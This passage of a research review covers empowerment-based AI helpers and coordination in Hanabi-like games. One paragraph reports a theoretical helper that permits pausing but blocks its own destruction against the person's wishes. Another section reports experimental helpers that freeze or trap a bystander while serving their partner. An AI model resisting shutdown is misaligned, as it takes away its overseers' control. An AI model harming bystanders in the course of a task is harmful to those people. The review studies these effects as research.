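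In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, the partner's apple lies at the end of a dead-end passage, from which few other states are within reach. A helper that looked only a short way ahead stood in the entrance and kept the partner out. With a longer look-ahead, the helper stayed out of the way, and in another grid it held open a door that the partner could not operate. None of the three look-ahead lengths they tried let AvE pass both tests.

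Franzmeyer and colleagues then used the entropy of the partner's next action as the measure of the partner's choice in two harder games. In a foraging game, where two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the helper did about as well as one trained on the partner's own reward. In a game of tag, where three helpers protect a partner from its pursuers, the helpers did better than those trained on the partner's reward. They suggest that the reward was hard to learn from because it arrived only when a pursuer caught the partner, whereas the measure of choice gave the helpers a signal at every step. The result doesn't show that knowing the partner's reward is useless or harmful.

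The entropy of the next action is an odd measure of choice, because a partner that switches between two useless moves scores as high as one that switches between two good ones. It worked in these games because the trained partners varied their actions most when they had several apples or escape routes within reach.

### Learning from what the partner actually does

Counting or sampling future states soon becomes impractical as the world gets larger. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a method that scales better, called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). Write $a_t$ for the partner's action at time $t$, $b_t$ for the helper's, and $s^+$ for the state a random number of steps later. The helper maximizes

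$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, I(a_t;s^+\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines both how far ahead $s^+$ tends to lie and how much later influence counts. There is no maximum over ways of choosing actions in this formula. It measures the influence that the partner has when it acts as it really does, which Myers and colleagues call effective empowerment.

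The helper learns by repeating three steps.

1. It plays with the partner and records the states and both agents' actions.
2. It trains three neural networks, each of which outputs a list of numbers. The first, $\phi(s,b,a)$, summarizes a state together with both actions, the second, $\phi'(s,b)$, leaves out the partner's action, and the third, $\psi(s^+)$, summarizes a future state. Training raises the product of $\phi$ and $\psi$ for a moment and a state that really followed it, and lowers the product for mismatched pairs. It does the same with $\phi'$ and $\psi$.
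3. It uses the difference between the two products as its reward for ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$\big(\phi(s,b,a)-\phi'(s,b)\big)^{\!\top}\psi(s^+)\;\approx\;\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,b,a)}{P(s^+\mid s,b)}+\text{constant}.$$

The ratio on the right is the factor by which the partner's action changed the probability of what came later. If the partner would have ended up in the same place whatever it did, the ratio is one and its logarithm is zero. The average of this logarithm over many moments is the mutual information in the objective.

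With two blocks on the grid, ESR eventually did as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than a helper that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested ESR in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a partner trained to imitate human play. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
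|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR won in every kitchen, but the helper that inferred the partner's reward was a weak opponent. It barely matched a random helper in two kitchens and did far worse than one in the third, so these results show little about how a good method of goal inference would compare. The tests also lacked a helper that knew the goal, so it is unclear how much ESR loses by ignoring it. ESR does seem to lose something in one recorded episode, where the partner put an onion into an empty pot and the helper added another to it, although a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues describe this as following the human's lead, but filling the second pot would presumably have produced a meal sooner.

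### When does more influence mean more success?

Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects effective empowerment to reward. Let $J$ be the reward that the partner can expect, averaged over the goals it might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under four assumptions,

$$J\;\ge\;\frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the partner picks its better actions. The assumptions are that the partner is noisily rational, that its possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states, that every state can be reached, and that the horizon is long enough ($\gamma$ is close enough to 1).

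The proof has two main steps. First, over a very long horizon the partner's current position stops mattering, so its current action can be linked to the distant future only through its goal. Second, a noisily rational partner's actions reveal its goal only if some serve that goal better than others, and the more they reveal, the more the partner must be gaining over acting randomly.

The result guarantees only a minimum reward, so a helper that raises $\mathcal{E}$ raises that minimum but not necessarily the reward. For the same $\mathcal{E}$, the minimum is lower when the partner is more rational, because $\beta$ is in the denominator. The result also depends on each of its assumptions.

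**The partner is noisily rational.** Suppose the partner mixes up the two doors and always goes to the wrong one. Its actions influence the future as much as before and still reveal which door it wants, but it never reaches that door. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this for any such mix-up, including one the helper causes by rewiring the controls. In the paper's example with two goals, the partner's path reveals 0.9 bits about its goal both before and after the rewiring, while its success rate falls from 90% to zero.

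**Helping by maximizing empowerment assumes that goals are spread uniformly over states.** But people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a partner who has three moves to reach one of four goals, in a room that also contains seven useless switches. One helper disables the switches and lets the partner reach any goal, while another enables the switches and blocks every goal. The partner's empowerment is 3.7 bits with the first helper and 9 bits with the second, because three flips of the switches can produce so many different sequences of states.

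This example concerns the maximum influence the partner could have. A partner that never touched the switches would have no effective empowerment with the second helper, but a noisily rational partner would touch them. When none of its actions brings it closer to its goal, it picks one at random, so more often than not it flips a switch. Over three moves, that gives it about 8 bits of influence, still more than it could have with the useful helper. Myers and colleagues note that if some goals are more common than others, the objective needs a correction in favour of the states that partners are more likely to want. Making that correction requires knowing what partners are likely to want.

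**The formula assumes that every state can be reached.** Suppose the partner faces eight one-way doors, each leading to a different room that it can never leave. If it picks a door almost at random, its choice reveals little about its goal but permanently determines where it will be. The partner then has almost 3 bits of influence, which the formula would take to imply more reward than it could possibly get. A helper of this kind is also most likely to get in the way when a choice is irreversible. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family whose decision to have a child leaves it with fewer holiday options. An assistant shouldn't try to prevent that decision.

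**The horizon is long enough.** Over a short horizon, an action affects what happens next whether or not it serves a goal, so the first step of the proof fails. This happened with the helper that guarded the dead end. The theorem does not specify how long the horizon must be. The experiments used $\gamma=0.9$, and a helper whose objective counted only its partner's influence at the present step did much worse.

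### Counting the goals a partner could reach

The switches and the rewired controls both cause trouble because empowerment counts outcomes without asking whether anybody could want them or get them on purpose. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a list of possible goals instead. For each goal $g$, they take the probability $C_g$ that the person would reach it if they were pursuing it, reduced if it would take long. The person's power is then

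$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones. Someone who can certainly reach any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. Switches that serve no goal on the list add nothing, and rewiring the controls so that every action leads to the wrong goal destroys the person's power altogether.

Because $C_g$ depends on how people really behave, this helper also accounts for their mistakes. A helper that maximizes ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham show that theirs would offer about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, or about six when $\beta=2$ and $\zeta=2$, because people pick the wrong item more often from a longer menu. If the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and delay matters little, the helper asks for confirmation once before it obeys. By Heitzig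 and Potham's formula, this raises the person's chance of getting what they want, discounted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice would do more harm, through delay and mistaken answers, than good.

The helper forms no belief about the person's goal, but it can still act against that goal. In one example, the person can pause or destroy the helper. For most parameter settings, the helper allows the pause but prevents its own destruction, even if the person wants to be rid of it, because destroying it would permanently reduce what the person can do.

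Heitzig and Potham suggest that their method could be combined with goal inference by weighting each goal in the sum by its current probability. If the helper never updates the probabilities, it only empowers its partner. The faster it updates them, the more it behaves like an assistant that serves the goal it has inferred.

### Writing only what is obvious

Coding assistants often write a long block of code that is right except for one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stop before making such assumptions. They reason that writing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write that part and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

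To make training examples, the researchers cut off a finished program at a random point and decide how much of the rest the assistant should learn to write. A language model estimates the probability of the text after the cut, given the text before it. The example includes the longest continuation whose total probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$, where the researchers choose $\eta$. With $\eta=0.32$, the limit is about 0.8. If the next three tokens (pieces of text) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the running product is 0.95, then 0.86, then 0.51, so the assistant learns to write two tokens and stop.

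This only approximates empowerment. Predictable text can't give the programmer much influence, but neither can some text that is hard to predict, such as a variable's name.

In simulations on 554 competition problems, one language model played the programmer and another the assistant. On average, the method nearly tripled the share of problems the programmer solved, compared with an assistant fine-tuned on ordinary continuations. The model playing the programmer had also written the training programs, which may have made it unusually predictable. However, the method also outperformed the alternatives when a different model played the programmer.

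Eighteen people then tried the assistant in a blind comparison with an untrained model that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

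The trained assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions, so people may have liked it because it interrupted them less. In the simulations, it also beat assistants with fixed short suggestions, which suggests that stopping in the right places helps somewhat. However, the study with people can't separate these two explanations.

### What these helpers still know about their partners

None of these methods estimates what its particular partner wants. It does not follow that they need no information about the partner.

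| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Which moves the partner can make |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Where the partner tends to go, or how it chooses its next action |
| Myers and colleagues | What the partner does in training, and which states follow |
| Heitzig and Potham | How a person would act under each possible goal |
| Ellis and colleagues | What a programmer is likely to write next |

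The first method needs information only about the partner's abilities, while the others need information about its policy. In the foraging and tag games, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the helper's reward directly from the partner's policy to avoid estimation errors. Ellis and colleagues did not give their predictor the programming problem, but a model that can predict the next lines of a program has probably learned a good deal about what the program is for.

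The corridor shows how much effective empowerment depends on the partner's policy. If the partner heads for door A 70% of the time and door B 30% of the time, its effective empowerment in a clear corridor is 0.88 bits. If crates block the way to B, the partner reaches A 70% of the time and gets stuck 30% of the time. There are still two outcomes with the same probabilities, so effective empowerment stays at 0.88 bits, while ordinary empowerment drops from 1.58 bits to 1. If the partner always headed for A, its effective empowerment would be zero with or without crates, and a helper trained on this measure would have no reason to clear them. The measure therefore depends on variation in the partner's behaviour, which comes partly from its goals and partly from noise.

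This information is implicit in Myers and colleagues' helper. After training, the helper no longer needs the three networks and chooses its actions from the current state. What it has learned about its partner is contained only in its policy, which would have been different if the partner had behaved differently. It has no separate component for the partner's goal, and its designers never had to list the possible goals. But it does have to observe the partner's actions and learn by trial and error with that partner.

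As in the corridor, an agent can help almost as well without inferring the goal if most of the help would suit any goal, as when blocks surround the partner. Inferring the goal matters more in a place like NOPA's simulated apartment, where the partner has many options and only a few are relevant.

### Harm to bystanders

A helper that increases its partner's influence may reduce that of other people in the same space, for example by pushing a crate out of its partner's way and into someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a helper, its partner and a bystander whom the helper is not trying to assist.

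They compare the trained helper with a reference helper. Let $Q_P(s,b)$ be the total effective empowerment the partner can expect from state $s$ onwards if the trained helper takes action $b$ now, and let $\bar Q_P(s)$ be what the partner can expect from the reference helper. Write $Q_B$ and $\bar Q_B$ for the same quantities for the bystander. Then $b$ is a local tradeoff action if

$$Q_P(s,b)-\bar Q_P(s)\ge\delta_P>0\quad\text{and}\quad \bar Q_B(s)-Q_B(s,b)\ge\delta_B>0.$$

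The action benefits the partner and harms the bystander, each by at least some minimum amount. Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander loses overall if the helper takes such actions often enough for the losses to exceed any gains from its other actions. This result nearly restates the definition, so the interesting question is how often this happens.

They generated random rooms on a five-by-five grid, with walls and movable boxes. The partner and the bystander each walk to a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it. They tested four kinds of helper: one that moves around the grid and can only push boxes, one that can also pull them, one that has no body and can move any box at any time, and one that can also freeze the bystander for three steps. For each kind, they trained helpers in 100 rooms, either to maximize the partner's empowerment or to infer its goal and serve it.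 The table shows the share of rooms in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the helper can do | Maximizes the partner's empowerment | Infers the partner's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Helpers that inferred the partner's goal harmed the bystander at least as much in every row, and significantly more in the last two, so ignoring the goal is evidently not the cause of the harm. These helpers froze the bystander whenever it moved near the partner. Yang and colleagues think they treated the bystander's movements as a disturbance, whereas the empowerment helpers planned as if the bystander moved at random and so already allowed for its movements. If that is right, even a very crude model of the bystander made the helper less harmful.

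In other rooms, helpers harmed the bystander less deliberately. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the partner had nothing to gain from freeing it.

The last case counts as harm only because the baseline is a helper that acts at random, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Compared with a helper that does nothing, it would count as a failure to help. The random baseline may also make helpers that can freeze people look better than they should, since a random helper with that power would sometimes freeze people too.

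The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of the partner's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 rooms where the ordinary empowerment helper had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the partner earned significantly less reward. The helper also has to know what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

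A plain sum also allows a large gain for one person to make up for another's loss of all influence. Heitzig and Potham rule this out by combining the power $I_h$ of each person $h$ as

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to whoever has least. Take two people with 1 bit of power each and $\xi=1$, which gives $P=0$. If one of them drops to 0 bits, $P$ is negative however much the other gains. The helper would therefore never take away one person's last choice between two options to benefit the other. So far Heitzig and Potham have worked out the consequences only for small theoretical examples, and the helper would need a model of how every person affected behaves, bystanders included.

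## What must teammates infer about each other's hidden information?

Teammates with exactly the same goals may still have to work out what the others know. The card game Hanabi isolates this problem. All players share one score, so nobody has a secret goal or gains by misleading the others. But they hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card in a stack, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team gets a token back when it discards a card or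 completes a stack. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and it scores zero if it loses three lives.

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed Hanabi as a test for AI. They calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to tell players both the colour and number of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore have to convey more with a hint than its literal content.

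### What a hint implies

In one of Bard and colleagues' examples, a player we'll call Ann tells Ben, who plays next, that one of his cards is red. The card is a red 1, which he can play at once, but Ann has told him only the colour. Ben can work out the rest. A third player, Cara, holds a blue 1 that Ann could usefully have pointed out instead, so Ann would hardly have mentioned his red card unless he could play it. Because she named the colour and not the number, Ben can also infer that he probably holds another 1 that he can't play, since "1" would have pointed to both.

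Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Ann tells Cara that one of Cara's cards is a 2. Cara will assume it is the white 2, which would fit, and play it. But it is a red 2, and the red stack is still empty. Ben, who plays before Cara, sees her card and foresees her mistake. Ann's hint makes sense only if Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays that card, Cara's red 2 now fits, and the team has placed two cards using one hint token. Ben had to work out that Cara would hold a false belief and that Ann had foreseen it.

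In both cases, Ben wants to learn something that Ann can see and he can't, namely his own cards. The inference has the same form as inferring a goal from a step in the corridor. If $x$ stands for the hidden cards and $a$ for what the partner did, then

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{old}}(x)\,\pi_P(a\mid x),$$

where $\pi_P(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the partner would do this if the cards were $x$. The literal content of a hint rules out cards that don't match it. Everything else a player can learn from the hint comes through $\pi_P$, the partner's policy.

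At the start of the game, only 1s can be played. Suppose a teammate points to just one of my cards and calls it red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s. Ignoring the other cards I can see, the chance that I can play it depends on how my teammate uses hints.

| The teammate's policy | Chance that the card is a red 1 |
|---|---|
| Gives hints at random | about 30% |
| Points to a single card only if it can be played | 100% |
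| Points to a single card only if it is a 5, which the team must not lose | 0% |

If I think the second policy is four times as likely as the third, the chance is 92%. I know the goal, which is the same in every row, but that doesn't tell me what the hint means. In the corridor, walking towards door A helps only a partner who wants door A. But a hint adds nothing to the stacks, so it is useful only if the receiver interprets it as the giver intended, and many interpretations would work equally well. A convention is a shared but arbitrary rule for which one to use.

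Learning agents settle on different conventions. Bard and colleagues trained several agents separately with the same algorithm. One used colour hints to tell its teammate that they could probably discard their fourth card, while another used different colours to show which card to play.

### The Bayesian Action Decoder

If everyone on the team knows everyone's policy, they can calculate how to update their beliefs. Their reasoning could still regress endlessly, with Ben considering what Ann thinks he thinks, and so on. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by giving the whole team one shared belief. Its program, BAD, repeats four steps.

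1. Every player computes the public belief, which is the probability of each possible set of hidden cards given only what all the players have seen. They all get the same answer because they all start from the same information.
2. An imaginary coordinator, who knows only the public belief and the cards on the table, chooses a complete rule for the player whose turn it is. The rule specifies an action for every hand that this player might be looking at, such as "if your teammate has a playable 1, name its colour, and otherwise discard your oldest card".
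3. The player looks at the teammate's real cards and does what the rule prescribes.
4. Everyone knows the rule and sees the action, so everyone rules out all the hands for which the rule would have prescribed something else. This gives the next public belief.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same imaginary coordinator in its proof about assistance games. Because the rule is deterministic, $\pi_P(a\mid x)$ is always 0 or 1 and the update only has to eliminate possibilities. An action is informative when the rule would have prescribed a different action for other cards, so the coordinator has to learn whole rules, not just single good moves. There are too many possible hands to list, so the program keeps a separate probability for each card and estimates the update from random samples.

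In two-player games BAD averaged 24.2 points, and its beliefs left 40% less uncertainty about the hidden hands than the literal content of the hints alone. Bard and colleagues put its average at 23.9. They compared it with an agent that had only a general-purpose memory and scored 22.7 after 20 billion turns of training. They consider the difference suggestive evidence that tracking beliefs helps, but it can't be much stronger than that because the two programs also differ in other ways.

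BAD's players run the same network with the same random numbers, so each can compute exactly which rule its teammate is following and never has to infer it.

### Scoring highly by following a code

Hand-written programs show that a team doesn't even need BAD's probabilities. HatBot, which plays five-player Hanabi, uses a fixed procedure to assign each visible hand a recommendation, numbered from 0 to 7, to play or discard one of its four cards. The player giving the hint adds up the four teammates' numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. The choice of hint can convey this remainder because there are also eight kinds of hint, a colour or a number given to any of the four teammates.

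Suppose the recommendations are 3, 0, 6 and 5. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. The teammate whose recommendation is 6 can't see their own hand but can see the other three, whose recommendations add up to 8, leaving a remainder of 0. They subtract that 0 from the total's remainder of 6 and get 6, their own recommendation. The other three do the same subtraction with the hands they can see, so all four learn what to do from one token.

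A related program, WTFWThat, encodes facts about the cards instead of recommendations. In Bard and colleagues' tests with five players, it averaged 24.89 points and got a perfect score in 91.5% of games. The best learning agent averaged 16.8.

These programs need the information that their teammates can see, and their behaviour closely follows it. But they decode every teammate's hints in the same way, without modelling what a particular teammate believes or is trying to achieve. The programmer has in effect built an assumption about how partners choose hints into the code, and it is correct as long as everyone runs that code.

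SmartBot, another hand-written program, deduces what its cards are by assuming that its teammates are also SmartBots. With other teammates, it can conclude that one of its own cards has no possible identity. When Bard and colleagues paired it with a learning agent, it crashed every time, and after simple repairs the pair scored zero.

### Self-play and cross-play

An agent is in self-play when it plays with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with, and in cross-play when it plays with agents trained separately. The best of Bard and colleagues' learning agents scored above 20 in two-player self-play. In cross-play their scores dropped sharply because the agents had learned different codes, and some got almost nothing with any partner but themselves.

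*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers scores 1.0, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. The nine look alike, so if both players try for 1.0, each has to pick one at random. They match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. If both pull the tenth lever, they score 0.9 every time.

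An agent that trains by self-play never learns this, because it controls both players during training. It settles on one of the nine levers and earns 1.0. An agent from another training run may settle on a different lever, so the two usually get nothing when they meet.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of the game, meaning the ways of relabelling it that change nothing of importance. In the lever game, one can swap the nine equal levers in any way, but not the odd one. If $\Phi$ is the set of all such relabellings, Other-Play looks for the pair of policies that maximizes

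$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big].$$

Here $J$ is the team's expected reward and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the second player's policy after a random relabelling. Pulling the third lever scores 0.11 by this measure, because the relabelling can move the partner's choice to any of the nine. Pulling the odd lever scores 0.9.

The method is easy to add to ordinary training. In Hanabi the symmetries are the colours, so before each game the program secretly shuffles the colour names for each player, and one player's red may be the other's blue. Training then eliminates conventions such as "red means discard your fourth card", because they fail most of the time, and keeps those that don't depend on particular colours, such as "play the card I point to".

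Other-Play requires no information about the individual partner, but it does assume a certain kind of partner. Hu and colleagues prove that if one player uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than use it too. But an agent that pulls the odd lever always gets nothing with a partner trained by self-play, because that is the one lever such a partner never chooses. Two agents can also fail to coordinate when both use Other-Play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a two-stage version of the lever game in which separate runs of Other-Play can arrive at equally good but incompatible policies, and proposes a common rule for breaking the tie.

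#### Starting from literal meaning

Off-Belief Learning, which followed in 2021, removes arbitrary conventions without needing a list of symmetries, by changing the policy an agent assumes when it updates its beliefs.

1. The agent interprets everything its partner has done so far as if the partner had acted at random. Then $\pi_P(a\mid x)$ is the same for all hands that fit the hint, so a hint conveys only its literal content.
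2. The agent learns the best way to play from now on, for itself and a partner who both hold such literal beliefs. It learns, for example, to point out 1s at the start of the game, when any 1 fits and a literal-minded partner can safely play it.
3. Training starts again at a second level, where the agent assumes that its partner's past actions came from the policy it has just learned. A player with that policy tends to point out cards that will soon be useful, so a hint now also implies that the card is worth playing. Further levels add further implications.

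In Off-Belief Learning, separate training runs should reach similar conventions because they all start from the same random play and derive each level from the one before. The pragmatic helper in the block game reasons in much the same way. It starts from a literal interpretation and then reasons one round further.

A small game called Cat & Dog shows what a team loses by reasoning at the first level. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If they have agreed that "on" means "cat", they earn 10 by using the light. If each has picked a meaning by tossing a coin, they agree half the time and earn 0 on average. If Alice reasons at the first level, she treats the light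 as meaningless and removes the wall, so the team earns 5.

### Playing with human-like partners

People have their own conventions, which no agent can derive from the rules. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, measured how much these conventions matter in two-player Hanabi. They trained stand-ins for human players on 101,096 games from a website whose regulars share a large collection of written conventions. The stand-ins first learned to imitate these games, then improved through reinforcement learning that penalized departures from human play. Other researchers can test their agents with the stand-ins online but get only 1,858 of the games to learn from. The table shows some of the scores.

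| Agent | Human games it learned from | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to play well with an imitation of people | 101,096 | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-Belief Learning, fourth level | none | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained to play well with an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation of people | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

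The stand-ins average 22.76 with each other. An agent that has learned their habits from the full set of games does almost as well, and Off-Belief Learning gets within two points of it without having seen any human games. This difference roughly measures how much it helps to know these players' conventions in advance. It helps somewhat, but much less than the collapse in Bard and colleagues' tests might lead one to expect. Other-Play's mean is well below its median, which suggests that it often plays well but sometimes loses all its lives and scores zero.

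Dizdarević and colleagues also tested how well most of the agents predicted real people's moves. The imitation agent trained on 1,858 games predicted best among the agents in the table with no more data than that, yet it had the lowest score. It predicted people's usual moves but played poorly in positions it hadn't seen. The agent trained to play well with such an imitation scored 19.41, although it predicted worse than every other agent except the self-play one. An agent evidently doesn't have to play like a person to play well with one. However, all of these scores come from games with stand-ins for people, and the researchers have yet to confirm them with real people.

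### Keeping track of what teammates know

In two-player Hanabi, both players see every hint and every card on the table. In other settings, some teammates may talk where others can't hear them. Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) built a game called SymmToM around this difficulty in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*. Three or four agents walk around a grid, and each starts with some pieces of information. On every turn an agent can say one piece aloud, but only agents in neighbouring squares hear it. The others can see that a conversation may be taking place, but can't hear what is said.

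An agent earns a point for each new piece it hears and for each listener to whom it says something new. Once it has collected every piece, it can visit its own recharge square, where it earns a large bonus and forgets everything it has learned from others. It therefore pays to know who already has what. (Each agent scores its own points, so this isn't strictly a team game, but speaker and listener both gain when the news is new.)

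Sclar and colleagues compared several learning agents. Some kept a table of who knows what, which they updated from what they heard and from guesses about what they didn't hear. Another could always look up who actually knew what. The averages below cover twelve versions of the game, with different grids, numbers of agents and amounts of information.

| Agents | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No memory | 22.6 |
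| General-purpose memory | 24.4 |
| Table of who knows what (best of three kinds in each version) | 33.6 |
| Access to what everyone really knows | 44.8 |
| Fixed routine, no learning | 64.0 |

The agents with true access did better than the best of those with a table in eleven of the twelve versions. In the remaining version, they scored 40 points against 61. On average, the agents lost about a quarter of the attainable reward because they had to guess what others knew.

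The agents in the last row follow a fixed routine. They meet in the middle of the grid and recite everything they know, one piece at a time. Once they have the full set, they go to their recharge squares and come back. They track what they know themselves but not what anyone else knows, and they still beat the agents with true access in nine of the twelve versions. Knowing what the others knew helped the learning agents somewhat, but they hadn't learned a good plan for using it, and agents who all follow a sensible routine hardly need it.

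#### Yōkai

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling, 2025) uses a game where a routine is harder to find. Nine cards of three colours lie face down, and two players have to group them by colour. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one card, and either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up. A hint card shows one or more colours that the card beneath it might have. Players can't talk, but they can learn from each other's moves. If I know one card is blue, and my partner looks at a second card and puts the two together, the second card is probably blue too.

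A player who thinks the cards are in order can end the game early for a higher score, but loses if the cards are out of order. Five people who played 25 games won 95% of them, and in 65% of all games they won by ending the game early. The best learning agent, which had a perfect record of every card it had looked at, won 72% and never won by ending a game early.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained an agent, ToMTrack, to predict the colours of all the cards and to pay special attention to its partner's last move. It had to remember for itself what it had seen, and it won 48% of games, against 44% for a similar agent without these additions. ToMTrack learned about one and a half times as fast, but this is weak evidence that the additions raised the final success rate, because each agent had only three training runs and results differed by around ten points between runs.

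The cross-play result was more striking. The researchers also tried Other-Play, first shuffling only the colours, then rotating the table as well. The results table gives average success rates.

| Agent | With its training partner | With a partner trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect memory | 72% | 9% |
| Perfect memory, colours shuffled | 73% | 16% |
| Perfect memory, colours shuffled and table rotated | 33% | 27% |
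| ToMTrack | 48% | 3% |
| ToMTrack, colours shuffled | 34% | 5% |
| ToMTrack, colours shuffled and table rotated | 21% | 8% |

Training ToMTrack to form beliefs about the cards did not help it with strangers, because it learned what its training partner's moves implied, and another partner's moves implied something else. With both kinds of shuffling, the agent with perfect memory does nearly as well with strangers as with its own partner, but it wins less than half as often as before. Much of its earlier success must have depended on private codes about places and colours.

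Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tested these agents in a position where the best move was obvious to anyone who could draw the inference about the blue card. The researchers ranked all possible moves by how likely each agent was to choose them. For the agent with perfect memory, moves based only on cards it had seen ranked about 14th on average, plainly wrong moves about 30th, and the move that required the inference about 87th.

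### Language models at the table

Language models haven't trained with a particular partner, but their training text includes material about Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 models play full games in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged between 15 and 18 points, while experienced people score roughly 18 to 23. The strongest trained agents are close to perfect when playing with copies of themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues cite a score of 24.61 for SPARTA, a program that searches ahead during play. The language models tested date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

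The scores also somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing its last life. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in their two-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues give such a team zero. When they paired DeepSeek-R1 with their human stand-ins, it averaged 5.4, or 9.9 if its instructions described the human conventions. Its median was zero both times, so its team lost all its lives in at least half the games. It did much better in three-player games, scoring about 14.5 points, more than any other agent limited to the public data.

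Some of the points were lost in tracking what the hints had ruled out, not in inferring a partner's intentions. The four best models scored between 1.2 and 3.7 points lower when they had to keep their own notes on this instead of getting a list from the game program. Mixing models did not cause the collapse in scores that trained agents suffer in cross-play. When Ramesh and colleagues put one stronger model into a team of weaker ones, the team scored between all-weak and all-strong teams, but they tried this with only one pair of models.

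Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, also found failures in a smaller version of Hanabi, mostly because one player assumed a convention that the other did not follow. Typically, the player receiving a hint assumed that every card a teammate pointed to should be played, but the player giving it had not meant that.

The same thing happened in Cat & Dog, where it is easier to see. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no strong reason to prefer either meaning of the light, then switched it on for a cat because that seemed usual. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning of "on" was "dog". Programs the models wrote to play the game often relied on alphabetical order, which fails if one player has the German rules, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

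The models did worse when told that they were playing with a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. The rest of the time, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. More capable models were not reliably better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe solution when several leading models did not, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

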